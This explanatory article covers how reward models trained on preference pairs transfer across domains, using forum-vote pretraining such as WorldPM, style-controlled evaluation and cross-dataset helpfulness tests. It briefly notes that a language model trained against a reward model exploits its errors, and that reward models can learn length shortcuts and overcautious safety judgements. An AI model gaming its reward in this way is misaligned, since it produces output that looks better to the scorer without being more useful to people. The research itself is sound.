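# Does preference data from one domain transfer to reward models for another?

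## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what can change between domains

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model learns to score responses from comparisons in which a person, or an AI standing in for a person, picked the better of two responses.

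Collecting preference judgements takes time and money. Several large public collections exist for everyday chat, but there are few for law or counselling, where few people have the training to judge the answers. Developers therefore often train reward models on general comparisons and hope the models also work in specialist domains. Whether they do depends on what the models learn from the comparisons and how the domains differ.

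### From a pair to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. For example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One response is to blot the stain and rinse it in cold water, and the other is to iron the shirt dry first. A judge chooses the first response. The training record contains the three texts and the judge's choice, but not the reason for it. Some judges also record how strongly they prefer the chosen response, but most developers discard that rating.

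To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the standard training method uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen response c to the rejected response d is then

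P = σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is −log P.

Suppose the model scores the cold-water answer 1.2 and the ironing answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives the judge's actual choice, the cold-water answer, a 69% probability. The loss is 0.37. If the judge had picked the ironing answer, the model would have given that choice only 31%, and the loss would have been 1.17. Training pushes the score difference in proportion to the probability the model gave the wrong outcome, so the less expected label would push it more than twice as hard (0.69 against 0.31).

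The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to both scores leaves every probability unchanged. As Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, a response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. They avoid the problem by training on ratings from 0 to 4 instead of on comparisons, which fixes the scale. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, applies the same point to domains. If the data compares poems only with poems and code only with code, nothing ties the scores of poems to the scores of code. Only the ordering of responses to the same prompt can transfer, so a developer can't conclude anything from a reward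 model's scores all coming out high in a new field.

Best-of-N selection draws N responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so only their order matters and any prompt-dependent offset cancels. In reinforcement learning, whether the offset matters depends on the algorithm. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that removes it by subtracting the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. Without such a step, a response can get credit for a high score that is due to an easy prompt. Most RLHF set-ups also penalise the language model for drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want and training against it will exploit its errors.

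Researchers mostly test reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* that accuracy on some older test sets peaks between 60% and 70% because the human judges disagreed. A score of 68% can therefore be close to the best possible on one dataset and poor on another.

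The reward models discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they output only a score. A generative reward model is trained to write out a judgement, often after some reasoning. A prompted judge is a general language model given instructions and two responses to compare. The difference matters for transfer because a developer can describe a new field's standard to a judge in words, whereas a discriminative model's standard is fixed in its weights. Lambert reports that generative models have tended to trail on reward-model benchmarks. That may depend on the training data, since Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, got better results from generative models than from discriminative ones trained on the same comparisons.

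### Prompts, responses and the criterion

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, treat a preference domain as a distribution of data with its own prompts, response styles, annotation protocol and artifacts. Here we need to distinguish only the prompts, the responses, and the criterion used to judge the responses. Each can change while the others stay the same.

A prompt shift is a change in what people ask. For example, a reward model trained on cooking questions might be used to score answers about tenancy deposits. The judges still want a correct and clear answer, but the model may not recognise a correct answer about deposits.

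A response shift is a change in the answers being compared. Answers from weak language models differ in whether they make sense at all, while answers from strong ones all make sense and differ in a detail. The two generations of NVIDIA's HelpSteer data give an idea of the size of this effect. Average response length rose from about 500 to about 1,500 characters. The correlation between rated coherence and rated helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, and the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. The prompts and the annotation procedure also changed, so the responses don't explain the whole difference, but Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to the stronger models that wrote them. A reward model that had learned to detect incoherence would have less use for that ability on the newer data.

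A criterion shift is a change in what counts as better. Suppose one answer to a question about a lease is friendly and plainly worded, while another is terse and cites the statute. A tenant may well prefer the first and a law firm's reviewer the second. Annotation guidelines introduce smaller shifts of this kind. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues told annotators judging code to check for comments and accepted coding style, and those judging multilingual responses to mark down answers in the wrong language.

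The criterion shift is the hardest of the three because the same pair can have opposite correct labels in the two domains. Under a prompt or response shift, one scoring function is still right in both domains, and more data or a stronger base model can bring a reward model closer to it, but under a criterion shift there may be no such function. Suppose the general model scores the friendly answer 1.2 and the terse one 0.4. The law firm prefers the terse answer, so the loss on its label is 1.17. If further general training widens the difference to 2, the model fits the source domain better, but its loss on the law firm's label rises to 2.13.

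Pooling the labels does not resolve the disagreement. If nine in ten labels on such a pair come from tenants, the loss is lowest where σ of the reward difference equals 0.9, so the model scores the tenants' preferred response about 2.2 higher than the law firm's.

In the clearest case, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the first set, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the second, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response, which was then treated as the worse one. Reward models that learned mainly helpfulness or mainly harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing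 relevant would score about 50%, so a score far below that means the model had learned something relevant but used it to prefer the worse response.

Yet a model trained on both sets learned both standards. This is consistent with the outvoting argument because a request for a robbery plan looks nothing like a request to edit a letter, so the model can use the prompt to distinguish which standard applies. The tenant and the law firm, however, might type the same question, and then the prompt would not show which standard to use.

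Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, prove that the error in the target domain is at most the error in the source domain plus K·W/2. Here W is a distance between the two distributions of prompts and responses, and K limits how sharply the score can change as its input changes. The proof assumes a single true reward function for both domains, so the theorem covers shifts in prompts and responses but not changes in the criterion. If tenants and lawyers judge identical pairs, for example, W is zero and the bound implies that the target error is no larger than the source error, which is false if the two groups prefer opposite responses.

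### Who judged the pairs

A dataset's criterion comes from its judges and their instructions. Most of the datasets below used human judges. The main exception is UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 because human judgements were too slow and costly to collect at that scale.

| Name | What it holds | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 general prompts, two responses each | At least three human annotators per response, from a pool of about 1,000 in the US |
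| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 comparisons in general chat, science, code and 13 languages other than English | Three to five human annotators per pair, with specialists for science, code and languages |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts, four responses each | GPT-4, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness |
| Anthropic Helpful | Conversations in which people seek help | Crowdworkers, picking the more helpful and honest response |
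| Anthropic Harmless | Conversations in which people try to provoke harm | Crowdworkers, picking the more harmful response, which counts as the worse one |
| RewardBench | Test pairs in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning | Mixed: existing ratings, correct against faulty solutions, refusals against harmful text; people verified the labels |
| RM-Bench | Test pairs in chat, code, maths and safety | Mostly construction: factual errors inserted into chat answers, code and maths checked against known answers |

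The same judge can also influence both the training and test labels. GPT-4 determined some of the labels in RewardBench's hard chat section, and Wang and colleagues argue that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. They also found that the correct and incorrect answers in the maths pairs came in different formats, so a reward model could appear to transfer to maths just by recognising the format of the correct answers.

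### Three ways to reuse comparisons

The simplest approach is zero-shot transfer, which applies a reward model trained only on source-domain comparisons to the target domain. It requires no additional data or training, and the source data alone determine the criterion the model uses to score responses.

Mixing means training one reward model on source and target comparisons together. In an early example, Cui and colleagues trained one model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three human-judged datasets. Across four human-judged test sets, average accuracy was 66.8% for the first model and 71.0% for the second. Nearly all of the gain came on the three tests whose training data was in the mix. On the fourth, a question-answering set that neither model had trained on, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The mixed model seems to have learned each target from that target's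 data more than it improved at judging in general.

In preference pretraining, a developer first trains a reward model on a very large set of general comparisons, then fine-tunes it on a smaller target set. Wang and colleagues, for instance, train *WorldPM* on 15 million pairs built from forum votes, then fine-tune it on sets of 7,000 to 800,000 human judgements. Because the target data comes last, it can correct a wrong criterion learned from the general data.

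The transfer gap is a model's accuracy on the target domain after training on target comparisons, minus the same base model's accuracy there after training on source comparisons. Wu and Choudhury machine-translated English questions and answers from Reddit forums into other languages, then trained separate reward models on the English and translated versions. On legal advice in Korean, the English-trained model reached 60% accuracy and the Korean-trained model 69%, a gap of nine points. On a forum of simple explanations in Chinese, the English-trained and Chinese-trained models both reached 68%, a gap of zero. Translation did not change the preference labels, so criterion shift did not contribute to either gap.

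The gap can be misleading when the two training sets differ in size. In another of their experiments, the source set was ten labelled examples from a safety dataset and the target set was the rest of that dataset. The source-trained models reached 82% to 86% and the target-trained ones 100%. Both sets came from the same domain, so the whole gap was due to the shortage of source examples.

Negative transfer occurs when adding source data makes a reward model worse in the target domain than leaving it out. It is separate from the gap between source-only and target-only training. For legal advice in Thai, training only on English data gave 63% accuracy and training only on Thai data gave 66%, but training on both gave 72%, so there was a gap but no negative transfer. On a test with informal, error-ridden posts, adding cleaned-up source data took accuracy on the simple-explanations forum from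 74% to 73%. With a thousand test pairs, a one-point drop could easily be noise, though a larger one would count as negative transfer.

### A shared core or separate standards

Some researchers expect preferences to share a common core across domains. They reason that people in most fields want correct, relevant and complete answers, so a reward model that has learned to detect those qualities should detect them in any field. Wu and Choudhury write of "domain-agnostic concepts", and Wang and colleagues conclude from their forum experiments that general preferences transfer across domains.

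HelpSteer2 offers some support. It excluded prompts that contained code because its annotators could not judge them. Yet a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on it scored 90.7% on RewardBench's reasoning section, half of which is code. The same base model scored only 65.6% on that section after training on Anthropic's comparisons and 54.9% after training on the original HelpSteer data, so if there is a core, reward models do not learn it from every general dataset. The leading models scored about 98% on the section. The format problem in the maths pairs makes all of these figures a little suspect.

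The other expectation is that each field has its own standard, which outsiders do not know and general data does not contain. HelpSteer3-Preference follows this reasoning, and required degrees from its science annotators and software work experience from its code annotators. It notes that leading AI companies were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, despite having the strongest language models. Datasets that use the same label may still apply different standards. Le and colleagues found that a reward model trained on HelpSteer3's helpfulness judgements lost much of its accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness judgements.

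Hardly anyone thinks that a lawyer's preferences have nothing in common with a layperson's, so the disagreement is largely about how much they share. The two views predict different results as developers add general comparisons from the source domain. If preferences in a field depend mostly on the shared core, the transfer gap should keep shrinking. If they depend mostly on the field's own standard, the gap should stop shrinking at some point, and only comparisons from people who know the field will close the rest.

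## Votes on public forums as training data for assistants

Readers of question-and-answer sites vote for the answers they like. Two answers to the same question with different vote totals make a preference pair, without a paid annotator. Forums therefore supply millions of general comparisons, enough to check whether a reward model keeps getting better at other tasks as the amount of forum data grows. But forum readers vote on human writing, and their topics and standards may have little to do with a chatbot's answers.

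### Preference pretraining in 2021

For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic built 5.8 million comparison pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million from Reddit comments. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the restored text as the better version. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on these pairs, then fine-tuned the models on a much smaller target set. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same models without first training them on the pairs.

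The targets were human-judged summaries, a test of picking the sensible ending to a passage, and five datasets of ethical judgements. With 500 target pairs, training on forum votes first clearly raised accuracy for models above about a billion parameters and did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. These were small tests, and each model was evaluated on held-out examples from the dataset it had just trained on. Only the summaries are much like the comparisons developers use to train assistants.

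Askell and colleagues got better transfer by splitting each pair of answers into two judgements about single texts than by comparing the answers directly. The model was trained to score the better answer higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and to do the reverse for the worse answer. On average, this method beat ordinary comparisons by 5 points after 500 target pairs and by 2 points after 5,000. They suspected that ordinary comparisons teach a detailed ranking, which fine-tuning then has to undo if the target task ranks things differently. They tested this on a simple case of criterion shift, pretraining models on one arbitrary order of symbols and fine-tuning them on another. The more the two orders differed, the more target examples the models needed.

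They also found that training on the preference loss alone transferred poorly. It helped when target pairs were very scarce, but with more pairs the model did worse than one that skipped the forum stage. Adding a second objective, predicting the text of the better answer, fixed the problem. They guessed that a model trained on the preference loss alone learns trivial features such as length.

### How WorldPM turns votes into pairs

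Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team returned to forum votes in May 2025 with *WorldPM*. For each post, they randomly drew two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and marked the one with more as chosen. On StackExchange, if the asker had accepted a reply, it got one extra upvote. Most posts have a single reply and many replies have no votes, so much of the raw data yields no pair.

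Some pairs are close. In one, a beginner asks where to find freelance web design work, and both replies give decent advice. The chosen reply, with 11 votes, warns that clients will expect a wider range of skills. The rejected reply, with 8, suggests building a portfolio from sample pages for friends and volunteer groups.

Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with margins of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more votes. They concluded that the margin doesn't matter, although wider margins might be expected to give cleaner labels. Their results are a little more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Between the narrowest and widest margins, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 85.2% on RewardBench, fell from 75.2% to 71.1% on RM-Bench, and hardly changed on human votes about chatbots.

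Wang and colleagues write that they keep the 2021 paper's binary approach, but the training they describe compares pairs of answers using only the preference loss, the method that had transferred worst for Anthropic. It worked much better with newer, larger base models and more data, so the 2021 result may not hold generally.

### Comparing the forums

To choose a source, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested it on chatbot answers with no further training. Besides RewardBench and RM-Bench, they used the benchmarks PPE and RMB. PPE includes votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from two anonymous chatbots, and right and wrong answers to questions with known solutions. GPT-4 judged most of RMB, with some human checking. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

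| Training data | RewardBench | Arena votes (PPE) | RM-Bench | Known answers (PPE) | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 84.4 | 62.8 | 72.5 | 62.1 | 76.7 |
| StackExchange, mathematics board only | 83.3 | 62.9 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 75.0 |
| StackExchange, filtered by a reward model | 84.9 | 63.5 | 73.5 | 64.1 | 76.3 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 59.5 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.2 | 60.9 | 57.7 | 66.1 |
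| Quora, filtered by a reward model | 85.4 | 62.2 | 74.4 | 62.9 | 76.1 |

Reward models trained on StackExchange votes scored higher on every test than those trained on votes from the other two forums. Training on only the mathematics board worked nearly as well as training on the whole network, and slightly better on Arena votes, which cover any topic visitors choose. Models trained on Stack Overflow, the programming board, scored 83.3% on RewardBench, and those trained on the remaining 170 or so boards together scored 85.7%. Wang and colleagues base their view that general preferences transfer across domains on these results.

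The result shows only that reward models can cope with a large change in prompts. All StackExchange boards share voting rules, moderation and a culture that rewards complete, accurate answers, so training on the mathematics board changes the prompts but leaves the criterion mostly unchanged. When the community changed as well, from StackExchange to Quora, RewardBench accuracy fell by 15 points. RewardBench also slightly favours the mathematics board, since one of its four sections consists of maths and code. Arena votes avoid that problem but separate the sources less, with a full range, from Reddit to StackExchange, of under eight points.

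Several things could explain why StackExchange works better. Its moderators remove thin replies, so both answers in a pair usually have some substance, and the model has to learn a subtler difference than whether the writer made an effort. Quora voters may also prefer an entertaining story to a correct explanation. The base model probably matters too. Qwen2.5 already encoded a great deal about what makes answers good or bad before it was trained on votes, and this training may mainly have taught it to express that information as a score. If so, a narrow set of pairs could be enough, provided the labels favor the better answer.

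In the filtering experiment, Wang and colleagues scored the Quora pairs with an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model and dropped every pair in which it scored the chosen reply below the rejected one. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.0% to 85.4%, higher than that of the model trained on unfiltered StackExchange. The main obstacle was therefore the vote-based labels rather than Quora's topics or prose, at least as measured by these benchmarks.

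But the filter also passes on the filtering model's own preferences. Wang and colleagues trained models on forum pairs that the filter would discard, and these models scored only 16% to 20% on RewardBench. Reversing their verdicts would give 80% to 84%, close to the models trained on the retained pairs. So both sets of models learned the filtering model's standard, but those trained on the discarded pairs learned it in reverse. Wang and colleagues took this as a reason not to filter, because they regard the contrary votes as real preferences, not noise. They may be right about the voters, but for a developer who wants to score chatbot answers, a sincere vote by another standard does as much damage as a careless one.

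*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) takes the opposite approach, keeping 26 million curated pairs and discarding 14 million. One version of the model was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

### What improves with 15 million pairs

For the main run, Wang and colleagues collected as much of StackExchange as they could, which gave about 15 million pairs. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. They tracked the loss on outside test sets during training, and the results differed by type of test.

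In adversarial tests, the rejected answer looks good but contains an inserted factual error, strays off topic or leaves something out. Loss fell as a power law for all three model sizes, so each doubling of the data cut it by the same proportion.

Larger models improved more on objective tests, which have checkable answers and cover programming, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. The smallest model improved on none of the six test sets. The 7-billion-parameter model improved weakly on two and got worse on some harder ones, including GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The votes were the same for every model, which fits the idea that much of the relevant knowledge comes from the base model.

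Wang and colleagues found that more training data did not improve results on subjective tests, which record what a judge liked, at any model size they tested. They used three such tests: votes from Chatbot Arena, trained annotators' ratings in HelpSteer2, and GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness in RMB. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

In safety tests, the large model kept its ability to recognise harmful content, but late in training it got worse on requests that only sound harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game. StackExchange votes contain few examples of that distinction.

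So forum votes fit the shared-core view for correctness and completeness, and the separate-standards view for taste. On the download page for *WorldPM-72B*, Qwen argues that the subjective results are flat because a subjective verdict averages over many qualities, and the model improves on some of these while moving away from the judges on others. Style is the quality Qwen could measure. As training went on, the model relied less on length and formatting, while some judges still rewarded both.

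Disagreement among judges also limits accuracy on such tests, but the forum models had not reached that limit. The 7-billion-parameter model agreed with 62.8% of Arena votes after training on 800,000 StackExchange pairs. The same base model reached 65.5% when trained instead on roughly 800,000 comparisons from RLHFlow, a large open collection of preference data.

### Separating style from substance

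To test the style explanation, Wang and colleagues adapted a regression from Chatbot Arena. The Arena ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to visitors' votes, which gives each chatbot a single strength score. A chatbot may win votes just because its answers are long and heavily formatted, so Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang proposed a correction in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024). *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the aim as estimating what people would prefer if every answer had the same style.

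The method starts by counting four things in each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read), its headers, its lists and its pieces of bold text. For each count, the style difference between answers A and B is

z = (count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B).

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. After rescaling the four differences so that they are comparable, one fits

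P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z),

where β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two chatbots and γ holds one weight for each style feature. A logistic regression finds all these numbers at once, by making the observed votes as probable as possible. The strengths then describe how well each chatbot does beyond what its style would predict.

Length had the largest style weight, which *RSI Arena* (2026) gives as 0.249 for the Arena in 2024. At that weight, if two chatbots are equally strong, the one whose answer is one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes. The weight depends on who is voting and what they are voting on. In the two rounds of votes that *RSI Arena* collected, it was 0.394 and 0.169, and the lower estimate was not clearly different from zero. The Arena has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025.

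For reward models, Wang and colleagues replace the difference in chatbot strength with the difference D between the reward model's two scores:

P(judge picks A) = σ(αD + β·z).

They fit α and the style weights β to the judges' choices in the test set, then compute the loss and accuracy from the combined number. For the uncontrolled result, they set β to zero. Suppose α is 1, the weight on length is 0.25, and the reward model scores A higher by 0.3, but A is shorter by two standard deviations. The combined number is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the prediction switches to B. If the judge picked B, the prediction is now correct, and the reward model is not penalized for ignoring length.

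Style control thus gives every reward model the same information about the judges' formatting preferences. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it can make the scores themselves misleading. If a test's wrong answers are mostly longer, the fitted weight on length can become negative, which raises accuracy without improving the reward model. Something like this probably happened on the chat section of RM-Bench, where a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on HelpSteer2 scored 51.9% without style control, about the same as guessing, and 78.3% with it.

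Style control substantially changed the results on the subjective tests for Arena votes and GPT-4's judgements. The gap between controlled and uncontrolled results widened with more training, as would be expected if the model was losing a preference for style that the judges still had. With control, the 72-billion model beat the 7-billion one except on GPT-4's judgements, where it stayed slightly behind. Performance still didn't improve with more data, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question. Results on HelpSteer2 were also flat, but style control barely changed them, so length and formatting cannot explain the lack of improvement there.

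Li and colleagues point out that the regression is observational, and that a longer answer may be better because it contains, say, the reasoning behind a solution. Subtracting the effect of length would then remove some quality too. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined about 137,000 votes from a chatbot arena run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 chatbots by ten ranks or more, but comparisons with external benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better. The strongest stable predictor of a win was varied vocabulary, which *WorldPM* does not control for. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji and emotional tone to the list of style features.

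### Length as an early shortcut

Askell and colleagues had guessed that preference training teaches models to score replies partly by length, and Wang and colleagues measured this on held-out StackExchange pairs. For each pair, they noted which reply was longer, which the model scored higher and which had more votes. They then computed the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no variables that is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when they always agree.

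Voters tended to favour longer replies, but the model's choices tracked length more closely than the votes did. A model that had learned the voters' taste exactly would have shown the same correlation with length, so this one was relying on length too much. This over-reliance shrank with more data and with larger models. The same pattern held for formatting marks, but was weaker.

Splitting the pairs by whether the preferred reply was longer or shorter shows how this happened. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where it was longer and 57% of pairs where it was shorter. Always picking the longer reply would have given 100% and 0%, so even then the model was using other evidence. After that, accuracy on the longer-preferred pairs stayed about level, while accuracy on the shorter-preferred pairs rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. A model trained on only a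 few thousand comparisons may therefore remain much less accurate when the preferred reply is shorter.

These are correlations, and only tests that change an answer's style but keep its content can show how much length itself affects the score. Still, best-of-N selection gives some further support. Wang and colleagues had *WorldPM* pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt. The chosen answers got shorter as training went on, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model.

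Whether that was an improvement depended on the judge. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, the large model's selections kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge picks the best answer "from a human perspective", they peaked at 0.6 million. The prompts also differ, but the difference in instructions plausibly explains much of the gap.

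### Fine-tuning after the forum stage

Qwen recommends fine-tuning *WorldPM* before use. To see what training on forum votes adds, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets, starting from either *WorldPM* or the base model, and ran both versions on 18 reward-model tests. The table gives the average gain from forum training in percentage points, calculated from their style-controlled scores, and the number of tests on which forum training made the result worse.

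| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | 7B: average gain | 7B: tests worse | 72B: average gain | 72B: tests worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.4 | 5 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 7 |

For the large model, the benefit of the forum stage nearly vanishes by 800,000 pairs. On RM-Bench's code section, the stage raised that model's accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% with HelpSteer2, but only from 72.2% to 73.5% with RLHFlow. The small model still gained about a point with the largest dataset. Without style control, the small model's average gains are roughly twice as large, at 5.3, 2.5 and 2.4 points, because the forum stage also reduces some of its bias toward style. On RM-Bench's chat section, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 gained 13 points without style control and 4 with it.

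Most of the losses are small, and some could be noise, but a few exceed 1.5 percentage points. With UltraFeedback, the forum stage lowered the small model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety section from 91.8% to 89.5%. With RLHFlow, it lowered the large model's accuracy on RM-Bench mathematics from 87.8% to 86.2%. The mathematics result is negative transfer on a subject that StackExchange covers in depth, so more forum data on a topic doesn't guarantee a benefit once the other data is plentiful.

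Fine-tuning could also erase the gains from training on forum votes. *WorldPM* alone scored around 90% on the adversarial chat test in RM-Bench. After fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, the large model scored 79.5%, about the same as without any forum training.

The shrinking benefit is consistent with forum votes mostly replacing comparisons that a larger dataset would have supplied anyway. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of size, because the datasets differ in other ways, including who or what judged them. Training on different-sized portions of a single dataset would be a cleaner test. Askell and colleagues did this with each of their datasets and also saw the gain shrink. Another limitation is that all 18 tests measure general chatbot quality, and none comes from a specialist field where comparisons are scarce.

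Wang and colleagues also trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on in-house comparisons, one with the forum stage and one without, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning. The forum stage raised the language model's scores from 56.6 to 64.5 on code, from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing and from 60.1 to 62.4 on mathematics. These gains are on top of Qwen's own preference data, which makes them more impressive than the RLHFlow results, but the benchmarks are also in-house and outsiders can't check them.

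### Outside tests and rival sources

No one seems to have independently repeated the 15-million-pair run. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to an outside test, though three of its researchers had also worked on *WorldPM*. They used several reward models to train four language models by reinforcement learning and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. The UltraFeedback version of *WorldPM* beat the next-best conventional reward model by 0.2 to 2.2 points in all four cases. However, it had 72 billion parameters and its largest conventional rival had 27 billion, so the advantage may come from its size rather than the forum votes.

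Dou and colleagues got even better results from POLAR, a 7-billion-parameter model that had never trained on forum votes. They pretrained it to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model, which needs no judgement of quality, and then fine-tuned it on human rankings. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 56.3 when trained against POLAR and 49.6 when trained against *WorldPM*.

The comparison isn't like for like, because POLAR scores each response against a reference answer. The POLAR paper's ablation on another language model separates the effect of reference answers from that of pretraining. A plain 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 59.7, adding reference answers raised the average to 60.8, and adding the pretraining raised it to 63.2. A large pretraining stage can evidently help without any votes, and it remains unclear how much of *WorldPM*'s benefit depends on what the voters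 preferred.

Researchers still use forum votes where no better record of taste exists. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains a large generative reward model to reproduce the order implied by Reddit votes on human-written stories. *WildReward* (2026) instead uses people's reactions in ordinary chatbot conversations as feedback. Without annotated pairs, its reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters matched or beat conventional ones, including some with 70 billion. Such conversations are as free as forum votes, and training on them avoids one shift that a model trained on StackExchange faces, from human-written to chatbot-written responses.

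## Training on one helpfulness or harmlessness dataset and testing on another

Reward models can be expected to do somewhat worse when transferred between forum answers, which people write, and chatbot answers, which language models write. Two datasets of chatbot answers that are both described as recording helpfulness should be much more similar. Le and colleagues trained reward models on one such dataset and tested them, without further training, on others described the same way.

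The helpfulness datasets were Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3-Preference (HelpSteer3 below) and UltraFeedback. The harmlessness datasets were Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University (PKU below), and RAIL, a smaller set labelled by criteria for responsible AI. The study mainly examines what happens when a weaker model supplies the labels, but it also includes reference models trained on each dataset's original labels. It calls these gold labels, though UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4. The reference models give the cleanest evidence on transfer, because the base model and training method stay the same and only the dataset changes.

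### Three helpfulness datasets

The table shows the average pairwise accuracy (%) of reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B over three training runs. The transfer gap, calculated before rounding, is in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 (11.7) | 73.5 (3.8) |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 (11.6) | 72.6 | 71.5 (5.8) |
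| UltraFeedback | 71.3 (8.1) | 64.7 (8.0) | 77.3 |

On each test, the model trained on the same dataset did best. The gaps average 8.2 points, and 8.7 for a second set of models built on Qwen3-8B. The standard deviation across the three runs was below 0.8 points for every accuracy, so most of these gaps are much larger than the variation between runs.

The HelpSteer3 model scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, 11 points better than guessing. The model trained on Anthropic's own data was almost 23 points better than guessing, so the HelpSteer3 model kept about half of that advantage. On UltraFeedback, it kept 86% of the advantage of the model trained on UltraFeedback. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness models fell below 50% on each other's data, but no model did in this comparison, so the three standards of helpfulness overlap a good deal.

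*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports a similar comparison with UltraFeedback as the only test, and the model trained on UltraFeedback was again the most accurate. The paper's explanation is that a reward model needs training data that covers the kind of responses in the test and teaches it to give responses widely different scores. SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, covered the UltraFeedback test best by the paper's measure, but the model trained on it separated responses by smaller margins and was less accurate.

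Transfer can work much better in one direction than in the other. Llama models lost 3.8 points when trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on UltraFeedback, and 8.1 points in the reverse direction. Qwen lost 2.2 points when trained on Anthropic Helpful and tested on UltraFeedback, and 8.3 in the reverse direction. A single measure of the distance between two datasets therefore can't predict transfer in both directions, and a developer who gets a good result in one direction can't assume the reverse would also work.

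A larger base model narrows the gap on some tests. Le and colleagues also trained smaller models, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen, on gold labels from half of each training set. Across both families, the average helpfulness gap was 10.4 points for the small models and 8.4 for the large ones. Nearly all of the improvement came on UltraFeedback's test, where the gap fell from 9.6 points to 4.4. On the two tests with human judges, it fell only from 10.8 to 10.5.

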